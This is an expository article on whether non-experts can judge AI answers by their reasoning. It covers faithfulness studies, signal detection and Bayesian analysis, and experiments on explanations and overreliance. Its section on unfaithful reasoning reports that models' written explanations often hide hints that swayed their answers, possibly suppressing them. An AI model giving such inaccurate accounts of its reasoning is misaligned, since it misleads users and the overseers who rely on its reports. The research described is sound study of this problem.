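# Whether non-experts can judge AI answers by the quality of their reasoning

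## What it means to judge an AI answer by its reasoning

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually give reasons with their answers. They run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it, and the same process produces both the answers and the reasons. An expert can check an answer directly, but a non-expert often has only the reasons to go on. A non-expert here means someone who lacks the knowledge to establish independently whether a particular answer is right, so a cardiologist is a non-expert on a question about roof trusses. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and AI safety have studied whether non-experts can use the reasons to tell right answers from wrong ones.

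Suppose that a patient asks a chatbot which of two treatments, A or B, gives her the better chance of recovery. The chatbot recommends B, in five steps:

1. A study followed 200 people with this condition, 100 on each treatment.
2. Of the people on treatment A, 67 recovered.
3. Of the people on treatment B, 82 recovered.
4. The two groups were the same size, so the totals give a fair comparison.
5. Treatment B therefore offers the better chance.

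She has never seen the study and would not know what to look for in it. The steps are orderly, the numbers are consistent, and the conclusion seems to follow.

### Where the text comes from

The patient's five steps could be any of three things, and she probably cannot tell which from the screen. They may be a justification, which is an argument the model generated to support an answer it had already produced. They may be a raw reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model generates before its final answer. Or they may be a summary of such a trace. Here, "explanation" covers all three and means the supporting text an AI gives for its answer, whether or not that text reflects how the AI reached the answer.

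Raw reasoning traces run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) per answer, according to OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*. Most users never see them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries, and the companies' documentation confirms this. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, a different model writes the summary, and developers using newer models receive a summary only if they ask for one. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and supplies a summary on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement. OpenAI makes the raw text available only for gpt-oss, its downloadable models, as its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. DeepSeek,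 a Chinese developer, returns the chain of thought alongside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*.

A reasoning summary can read like a person thinking aloud and still contain little that bears on the answer. In OpenAI's sample, a developer asks for the capital of France. The summary consists of several first-person sentences about keeping the reply brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, and the answer is a single sentence naming Paris.

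### Four properties that come apart

An answer can be right, and the argument for it can be valid, meaning that each step follows from what came before. An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led the model to its answer. A text can also be convincing, meaning that readers tend to believe it. Non-experts directly experience only how convincing the text is, and would like to infer from that whether the answer is right.

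The chatbot's answer to the patient is wrong, though its reasons look good. In this invented study, doctors gave treatment A mostly to severe cases and treatment B mostly to mild ones. Among severe cases, 48 of 80 people recovered on A (60%) and 10 of 20 on B (50%). Among mild cases, 19 of 20 recovered on A (95%) and 72 of 80 on B (90%). Treatment A did better in both groups, and B has the higher overall recovery rate only because most of its patients had mild cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The chatbot's numbers are all accurate, and its mistake is in step 4, which sounds like a sensible precaution.

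An answer can also be right when the reasoning behind it is bad. A pupil asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct, even though crossing out matching digits is not a valid way to simplify fractions.

A valid argument can still mislead the patient if it starts from a false premise. If an argument is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion must be true, so a reader who could check both would not need to trust the system. But a non-expert often cannot check the premises. She may then rely on surface cues, such as length, fluency, tone or jargon, which a reader can notice without following the argument. How much evidence a good-looking argument provides also depends on how often the system is right overall.

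Faithfulness is a further, separate property. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a standard definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in which a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Reasoning text is unfaithful if it includes things that played no part in the prediction or omits something that did. Suppose the patient had mentioned that her sister was happy with treatment B, and this remark tipped the model towards B. The five steps would then be unfaithful, however good they were as an argument.

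Whether that should bother her depends on how she uses the text. A mathematician who can check every line of a proof does not care how its author came by it, because a proof composed after the fact can still be valid. A reader who cannot check the lines treats the text as evidence about the process behind the answer, as one might trust a plumber who seems to have looked carefully at the pipes. An unfaithful explanation is poor evidence of this kind, because the careful process it describes may never have happened. Even a faithful explanation would not be enough for her. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish a trace from the form in which a user sees it, and note that an accurate or faithful trace can still make an error hard to find.

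### Evidence that explanations can be unfaithful

The usual test uses hints. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint attached, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the underlying idea, which is that anything in the question that affects the answer should do so through the written reasoning. A hint that changes the answer but leaves no trace in the reasoning has bypassed it.

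Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023, using older models. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that suggested answers and similar biasing features swayed the models without appearing in the stated reasoning. The problem persisted in models trained to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two such models with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so taking length as a sign of care could mislead a reader.

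Young then ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Rates of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low figures of 2025 do not hold for every model. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answer texts did, and the answer text is the part that every user, including the patient, sees. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their output. A keyword count cannot really establish that, since a short answer leaves out most of what a long trace contains, but either way most answers don't tell the reader about the hint. The percentages also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

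Hints are artificial, and two studies from September 2026 looked at ordinary reasoning steps instead. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step mattered by restarting a model many times from successive points in its own trace and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, but this step changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might lie in the coordinates of point A, found a wrong sign, and its chance of reaching its final, correct answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two self-checks look alike on the page. AI judges that read the traces could only partly identify the decisive steps, and did worst on responses that ended in a correct answer.

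Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led to a right answer, altered one step, cut off everything after it and made the model carry on. This is a planted error, a mistake that researchers insert in otherwise correct reasoning so that they know where it is. With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, altered numbers in school arithmetic problems led to a wrong final answer only 3.9% of the time. On a harder set of arithmetic problems the same kind of alteration did so 64.5% of the time. A reader who spots a mistake in the working of an easy problem therefore has weaker grounds for rejecting the answer than she might think, and on a hard problem she has much better ones. (A model's own mistakes may behave differently from inserted ones.)

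Both September studies used small open-weight models. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the studies on the leading commercial systems, because the method requires the raw trace.

### Measuring how well people judge

Suppose a group of non-experts sees 200 AI answers, 100 right and 100 wrong, and labels each one "correct" or "incorrect". The right-acceptance rate is the share of right answers they label correct. The wrong-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers they label correct. This is the natural measure of overreliance, which means following an AI answer when it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of all 200 judgments that are right.

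In the invented results below, one group sees only the answers. Three other groups see the same answers with explanations, written in a different style for each group.

| What the group sees | Right answers accepted (of 100) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Accuracy | Discrimination (d′) | Readiness to say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Confusing explanation | 63 | 63 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.33 |
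| Persuasive explanation | 80 | 63 | 58.5% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Informative explanation | 95 | 63 | 66% | 1.31 | 0.99 |

Discrimination is how well people's judgments separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual measure for yes-or-no judgments comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew up around tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen:

d′ = z(right-acceptance rate) − z(wrong-acceptance rate)

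The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. For the group that sees the answer alone, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.51. A person who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero, whether she accepts nearly all of them or hardly any.

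The formula assumes that each answer seems more or less plausible to the reader, and that she says yes when its plausibility passes her threshold. Right answers seem somewhat more plausible to her on average than wrong ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. Lowering the threshold makes her accept more answers of both kinds without making her better at telling them apart. The table's last column gives the average of the two z-values, which measures her general readiness to say yes. (Textbooks usually reverse the sign and call it the criterion.) The threshold leaves d′ unaffected only if plausibility follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, so small differences in d′ between groups with very different thresholds may mean little.

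With the persuasive explanation, people accept 20 more right answers and 23 more wrong ones than with the answer alone. Their d′ stays at 0.51, so the explanation has lowered their threshold for accepting an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy still falls from 60% to 58.5% because it depends on the threshold as well as on discrimination. It also depends on the share of answers that are right. Someone who accepts every answer scores 50% here but would score 90% if 90% of the answers were right.

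Suppose a study reports only that explanations raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 63%. All three explanations in the table fit that report. With one, people can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. With another, they can tell them apart exactly as well as before, and with the informative explanation they do so far better. Readers can't know which of these happened unless the study also reports how often people accepted right answers.

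Some studies report another quantity that is easy to confuse with the wrong-acceptance rate. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With the informative explanation, people accept 158 answers, 63 of them wrong, so false trust is 40% although the wrong-acceptance rate is 63%. With the answer alone, false trust is also 40%. Palod and colleagues note that a user can keep false trust low by rejecting almost everything.

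Yes-or-no judgments don't show how sure people are. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often the answers are correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measures it by grouping judgments by confidence, taking the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The paper measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

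A reader can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If she states 50% confidence in every one of the 200 answers, she is perfectly calibrated because half of them are right, but her ratings are useless for choosing between them. If she instead states 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one, she separates them perfectly, but her average calibration gap is 45 percentage points.

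## The theoretical argument: what a non-expert can learn from an argument

The patient's difficulty goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Philosophers now usually discuss the version in Goldman (2001), *Experts*, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which of them to believe. She has no opinions of her own in the field, or none that she trusts enough to use, and she can't become an expert in time. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, and Goldman asked whether she could have good reasons for it.

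### Checking the argument and judging the arguer

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' assessments of the two (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Some of this evidence can be very informative. In a study he cites of published reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors had unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But only the arguments come with a chatbot's answer, so the patient has to look elsewhere for the rest.

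An argument can help the patient in two ways. The first is by giving her direct justification for the conclusion, which requires good grounds to believe the premises and to believe that they support it. Goldman thinks this is hard for a novice because much of an expert's argument consists of esoteric statements, whose truth only people in the field can judge. Outsiders can judge exoteric statements too. In the chatbot's five steps, the patient can see for herself that 82 is more than 67 and that two groups of 100 make 200. Step 4, where the chatbot infers a fair comparison from groups of equal size, is esoteric for her. She understands the sentence but can't tell whether it is true, and because it contains no jargon, she may not realize that she is missing something. A novice also tends not to know the facts that would undermine an argument, such as the fact that doctors gave treatment A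 mostly to severe cases.

A listener gets indirect justification for a conclusion by judging the person who argues for it. Suppose two doctors debate treatments in front of a patient. Whenever the second offers evidence, the first offers a rebuttal, and the second never manages to rebut the first. The patient can't judge any of the rebuttals, but she can still infer that the first doctor probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this pattern dialectical superiority and considers it a reasonable though inconclusive sign of expertise.

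He is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies. They may mean that a speaker has already thought the matter through, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses reply the same way. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

### Less hopeful and more hopeful replies

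Levy (2024) thinks in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that even dialectical superiority is of little use in the disputes where novices most need help. Rebuttals that convince a layperson show that the speaker knows the debate and argues well, but an industry's paid advocate can do both. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

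Levy's wider objection is that using Goldman's criteria properly takes expertise. For example, a consensus among experts counts for more if they reached it independently. But scientists rightly rely on one another, and the right amount of reliance differs from field to field, so an outsider can't easily tell a healthy consensus from groupthink. Levy accepts that people use the criteria and can gain knowledge by doing so. He thinks they do this by extending trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which works for people who trust the right sources to begin with. He cites more hopeful views from Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that ordinary citizens can tell reliable experts from unreliable ones, and Johnny Brennan, who suggests more cautiously that novices could choose better if they examined how they judge experts. Levy replies that people on the wrong side of a dispute use the criteria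 too, and that nothing shows they use them any worse.

Agreement between experts matters here because a doubtful user can easily put the same question to a second chatbot. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, since they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Even partial agreement can be worthless as evidence, as when a second adviser agrees with the first 80% of the time whether the first is right or wrong. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle behind this argument and gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority. Still, he grants that there is something important in the principle, which he explains with economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them. Two chatbots that learned from much the same text may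 well share mistakes, so the user should ask how often the second would be wrong when the first is.

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) proposes a reason why a reader might stop checking too soon. Nobody can investigate everything fully, so people take confusion as a sign to keep thinking and clarity as a sign that they have thought enough. He considers this hypothesis plausible but says it needs more testing. If it is right, a text that merely feels clear can lead a reader to stop checking before she finds the flaw. Someone who wants to mislead her also has an advantage over an honest author, who has to be accurate as well as clear.

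Trusting ideas because they are easy to understand can be reasonable. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that ease of processing is a useful guide to truth when most of the statements people encounter are true, and more useful as the share of true statements grows. People can also unlearn the habit when it misleads them, provided they notice their mistakes. A bad theory of bridge-building is exposed when bridges fall down, but many mistaken beliefs have no such visible result. Nguyen suggests becoming suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, much as people have learned to distrust food that is a little too delicious. He doesn't discuss the drawback that suspicious readers will also reject right answers that are clear because their author understood the subject.

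Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics, and he stresses that a system can mislead people without anyone intending it to. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about chatbots. They argue that fluent language gives a strong impression of professional authority, and that most citizens have never before met a machine that could pass for an expert through its use of words. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) states that non-specialists cannot reliably judge whether an AI's health advice is clinically appropriate, because they lack the structured knowledge required. The paper gives no measurements to support this claim.

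The chatbot user is worse off than Goldman's novice in one respect. She usually has a single adviser, so she can't learn anything from an opponent's failure to reply. She can raise objections herself, but a chatbot will usually answer them quickly and fluently whether or not its original answer was right.

### The argument as arithmetic

How much a good-looking argument is worth depends on how often the system is right, how often its right answers look sound to the reader, and how often its wrong answers do. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the three:

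posterior odds = prior odds × P(looks sound | right) / P(looks sound | wrong)

Odds are the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so a 70% chance gives odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The prior odds are the odds before the non-expert reads the reasoning, and the posterior odds are the odds after she reads it. P(looks sound | right) is the share of right answers whose reasoning looks sound to her, and P(looks sound | wrong) is the same share for wrong answers. Statisticians call the first share divided by the second a likelihood ratio. If she accepts exactly the answers whose reasoning looks sound, the two shares are her right-acceptance and wrong-acceptance rates.

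If a system is right 70% of the time, 1,000 of its answers will include about 700 right ones and 300 wrong ones. If 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones look sound to a reader, then 630 right answers and 180 wrong ones look sound, so an answer that looks sound is right 78% of the time. The formula gives the same result, since prior odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 give odds of 3.5, or 78%. If she sees a flaw in an answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the chance that the answer is right falls to 37%.

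The table adds two variations. In the second row, more of the wrong answers look sound, as might happen if developers had trained the system on people's ratings. In the third row, the system is right more often. All the figures are invented.

| Answers that are right | Right answers that look sound | Wrong answers that look sound | Chance right if it looks sound | Chance right if it looks flawed | Accuracy if she accepts everything | Accuracy if she goes by looks |
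|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% | 70% | 75% |
| 70% | 90% | 85% | 71% | 61% | 70% | 67.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 97% | 83% | 95% | 87.5% |

In the second row, she learns almost nothing from seeing that an answer looks sound. In the third, she can be 97% sure of an answer that looks sound, but she could have been 95% sure without reading the reasoning.

The last two columns compare a reader who accepts every answer with one who accepts an answer only if its reasoning looks sound. The second reader does better only in the first row. In the other two rows she does worse, because most of the answers she rejects are right. This comparison treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. But a patient with a lot to lose from a wrong answer might sensibly ask a doctor when the reasoning looks flawed, even if the answer is still probably right.

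A figure like 60% could come from direct checking alone. Perhaps four in ten wrong answers contain a mistake in an exoteric step, such as a sum that doesn't add up, and the reader catches all of these. The other six go wrong in steps she can't follow, as the chatbot did in step 4. A better system might make fewer simple mistakes. It would be right more often, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes would be in steps she couldn't check. If it were right 95% of the time and 85% of its wrong answers looked sound, finding that an answer looked sound would raise her confidence in it by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

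In that case nearly everything depends on the prior odds, which she has to base on other evidence. Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence, though it is unclear how she could check an expert's past answers in a field she doesn't understand. His solution is that an esoteric statement, which only experts can judge, can become exoteric, so that novices can judge it too. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a repair has worked.

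This won't always help the patient. If she takes treatment B and recovers, she still won't know whether A would have given her a better chance. A system's record on questions whose answers eventually become obvious may also be a poor guide to its record on the others.

### Finding a flaw and finding none

In the first row of the table, the chance that the answer is right rises by 8 percentage points if the argument looks sound and falls by 33 if it appears flawed. This is partly because an argument is sound only if every step is, including the esoteric steps that a novice can't judge. Those steps may be wrong even if she finds no flaw in the rest. But a single bad step makes the argument unsound, and that step may be one she can check.

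The size of the difference depends on how often each result occurs. Before she reads the reasoning, she puts the chance that the answer is right at 70%, and her two possible estimates afterwards must average 70% when weighted by how often each occurs. Since 81% of the answers look sound, a small rise for those balances a large fall for the other 19%. More generally, an apparent flaw moves the odds further than a sound appearance whenever the percentages of right and wrong answers that look sound add up to more than 100%, as 90% and 60% do. For a very suspicious reader, a sound appearance would move the odds further. If only 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones looked sound to her, a sound appearance would multiply the odds by 4, and an apparent flaw would divide them by only 1.5.

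Some right answers look flawed only because the reader has misunderstood a sound argument. Suppose she can confirm some flaws, for instance by redoing a calculation, and finds a confirmed flaw in 2% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. If the answer again starts with a 70% chance of being right, a confirmed flaw lowers that chance to 16%, while finding none raises it only to 75%. Even a confirmed flaw doesn't prove the answer wrong, because bad reasoning can lead to a right answer, as it did for the pupil who simplified 16/64.

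### Long arguments

Suppose a careful reader wrongly doubts 2% of sound steps, and her doubts are independent of one another. The chance that she gets through a sound argument of *n* steps without doubting any of them is 0.98 to the power *n*. She will therefore doubt at least one step in about 10% of sound five-step arguments, 64% of sound 50-step arguments, and 98% of sound 200-step arguments.

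Her doubts therefore mean less in a long argument. The next table assumes that 70% of answers are right, and that the reasoning contains no bad steps when the answer is right and exactly one when it is wrong. The careful reader notices the bad step 40% of the time. The skimming reader is a tenth as likely to notice it and a tenth as likely to doubt a sound step.

| Reader and argument | Sound arguments in which she doubts nothing | Chance right if she doubts nothing | Chance right if she doubts something |
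|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 5 steps | 90% | 79% | 33% |
| Careful, 50 steps | 36% | 79% | 66% |
| Skimming, 50 steps | 90% | 71% | 63% |

If an argument has five steps, doubting any of them is a strong reason to distrust the answer. If it has 50, a doubt lowers the chance that the answer is right only from 70% to 66%, because the careful reader doubts some step in most arguments, good or bad. Finishing without doubting any step is as informative as it was with five steps, but happens much less often. If she skims to save effort, she again finishes most sound arguments without doubting a step, but learns almost nothing from doing so.

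She could instead recheck each step she doubted. If the two checks were independent, and she kept only the doubts she had both times, she would still doubt something in only 2% of sound 50-step arguments. Rechecking would work for doubts that come from haste or a misreading. But a non-expert often doubts a step because she lacks the knowledge to follow it, and she will still lack it on the second reading.

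## Experiments that add an explanation to an AI answer

To find out what an explanation adds to an AI answer, researchers show people the same answers with and without one. They start with answers they know to be right or wrong, prepare an explanation for each, and randomly assign participants to see one version or the other. Some participants must see only the answer, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether people were following the answer or the explanation.

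Researchers can show each person one version of the AI's answers, or show everyone every version, each on different questions, so that a person's general trust in AI affects all versions equally. Some also ask people for their own choice before revealing the AI's, which shows who changed their minds.

### Early results

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, studied whether a person and an AI system could make better decisions together than either could alone. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, although researchers had hoped they would help people keep the AI's good advice and reject the bad. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite this paper as one of several studies in which people relied more on incorrect advice when it came with an explanation.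 Most of that research used specialized systems that sorted things into categories, and many of the explanations were highlighted words or charts.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations written by ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5). They took 200 claims, half of them true, from a collection people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool other people. For each claim, ChatGPT received the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, said whether the claim was true, and explained why in a short paragraph. It judged 78% of the claims correctly. The researchers then divided 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims.

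People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 74% for those who read ChatGPT's explanation, which included its verdict, and 73% for those who read the Wikipedia paragraphs instead. People who read the explanation took about one minute per claim, while those who read the paragraphs took two and a half.

People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged claims correctly 87% of the time when its verdict was right, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people with no help were correct 49% of the time. The readers would have done slightly better overall by accepting every verdict, because ChatGPT was right 78% of the time.

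The explanations seem to have made people much readier to agree with ChatGPT, and also somewhat better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. People who saw the explanations accepted 87% of the right verdicts and 65% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.74. People who saw only the claims never learned ChatGPT's verdicts, but their own judgments matched 61% of the right ones and 51% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.25. With 16 people in a group, the difference in d′ could still be chance. No group saw the verdicts without the explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's reasons from the effect of its opinion.

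When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave (40.7% of the time) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim stated that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but wrote in its explanation that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can notice this contradiction without knowing any American history. People who accepted wrong explanations often said that the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

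Another group saw ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. On the claims where its ordinary explanation was wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35% to 56%, but on the others it fell from 87% to 73%. ChatGPT could often argue convincingly for the wrong side, so people choosing between two arguments sometimes picked the wrong one even when the ordinary explanation was right.

### Testing the explanation separately

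Kim and colleagues' second study includes the comparison that Si and colleagues' experiment lacks. In August 2024 they recruited 308 adults in the United States and gave each of them eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, with answers from "Theta", a fictional AI system. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Each participant saw one answer for each of the eight combinations, so half the answers were wrong. The researchers did not tell participants this or give them any feedback, and told them not to search the internet.

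The researchers wanted questions that most people couldn't answer. They wrote 32 based on two children's books of strange facts, tested them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. For each question, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct, and separately why the wrong answer was correct. They made the bare versions by deleting the explanations and leaving the answers unchanged.

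Among answers without sources, adding an explanation raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and for wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The rise was larger for right answers, but the paper reports no statistically significant difference between the two rises. Adding sources instead of an explanation lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%.

Even without explanations, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because of how the researchers chose the questions. If most people get a question wrong, the wrong answer usually sounds more plausible, so judging by plausibility works worse than guessing. Discrimination (d′), which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was −0.33 for bare answers and −0.17 for explained ones. The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers. They didn't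 measurably reduce discrimination, and any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The participants' ratings show more clearly how little they could tell from the text. On a seven-point scale of whether Theta had justified its answer well, explained answers averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. Explanations also made participants more confident in their final choice, whether the answer was right or wrong. With an explanation, the share of cases in which they wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 28.2% for right answers and from 65.3% to 27.6% for wrong ones. People felt they had heard enough, as Nguyen's account of clarity would predict.

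Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta says that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then puts Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. In another, it says that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, then gives 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. (These figures combine answers with and without sources.)

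The researchers had reason to look for this, since participants in an earlier think-aloud study had treated contradictions as a warning. But they found the contradictions in ChatGPT's explanations rather than planting them, so they were comparing three particular questions with nine others, which may differ in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether one would also have made people less likely to accept a right answer. The researchers thought most people could notice these contradictions, but people still agreed with the wrong answer in about seven in ten judgments.

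### Other tasks, other results

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Each participant looked at data on 15 students, such as grades and whether they owed tuition, and made a prediction. An AI then made a suggestion, and the participant predicted again. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which data had counted most towards it, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or written text. The analysis covers 283 people.

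When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none. The paper describes this as being 6.5 times as likely to switch, which overstates the difference. If 30% of people switched without an explanation, for example, multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise the share to about 74%, or roughly two and a half times as high. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 21.7, and it comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers began after their original plan had failed. The people with text explanations and those with none also took part in different rounds of the study and saw suggestions from different AI systems, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

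Text explanations persuaded readers with no previous AI experience about as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. These readers switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right. Readers with AI experience switched less often, at 51.1% and 36.9%, and told the two cases apart a little better.

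Many participants barely read the explanations. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to pick the obviously wrong option, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. That case was the easiest of the set, and the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. They were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestions, which were right 73% of the time. As in Si and colleagues' study, the person and the AI together did no better than the AI alone.

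*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no effect of explanations on whether people followed the AI. The study gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and they could click to read two documents with the evidence on the same page. One group saw nothing more. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

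The table compares these results with those of Si and Kim. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates reported in the papers.

| Study and what people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: claim only, AI verdict hidden | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Si and colleagues: verdict with explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
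| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Kim and colleagues: answer with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Warren and colleagues: verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Warren and colleagues: with explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Warren and colleagues: with explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

Warren's participants were much better than Kim's at separating right answers from wrong ones, and they did equally well with and without an explanation. This is probably because they read the evidence. Only three of the 208 never opened a document. Explanations did reduce how much people read, apparently without making their decisions noticeably worse. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Some participants said that the explanations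 helped them spot errors in the AI's logic, and that they checked whether the explanation matched the documents.

These people may have accepted so few wrong answers for other reasons. Participants may find "Do more research" easier to choose than "the AI is wrong", and choosing it has no downside for them. The questions also differed from Kim's, which were unusually misleading. The study found no difference between groups, but it had only enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a small one.

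Adding reasons seems to have made the AI's help less useful in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. In the study, 228 people screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions in all, either without AI, with an AI recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were non-expert screeners from the community, although a press report calls them experienced evaluators.

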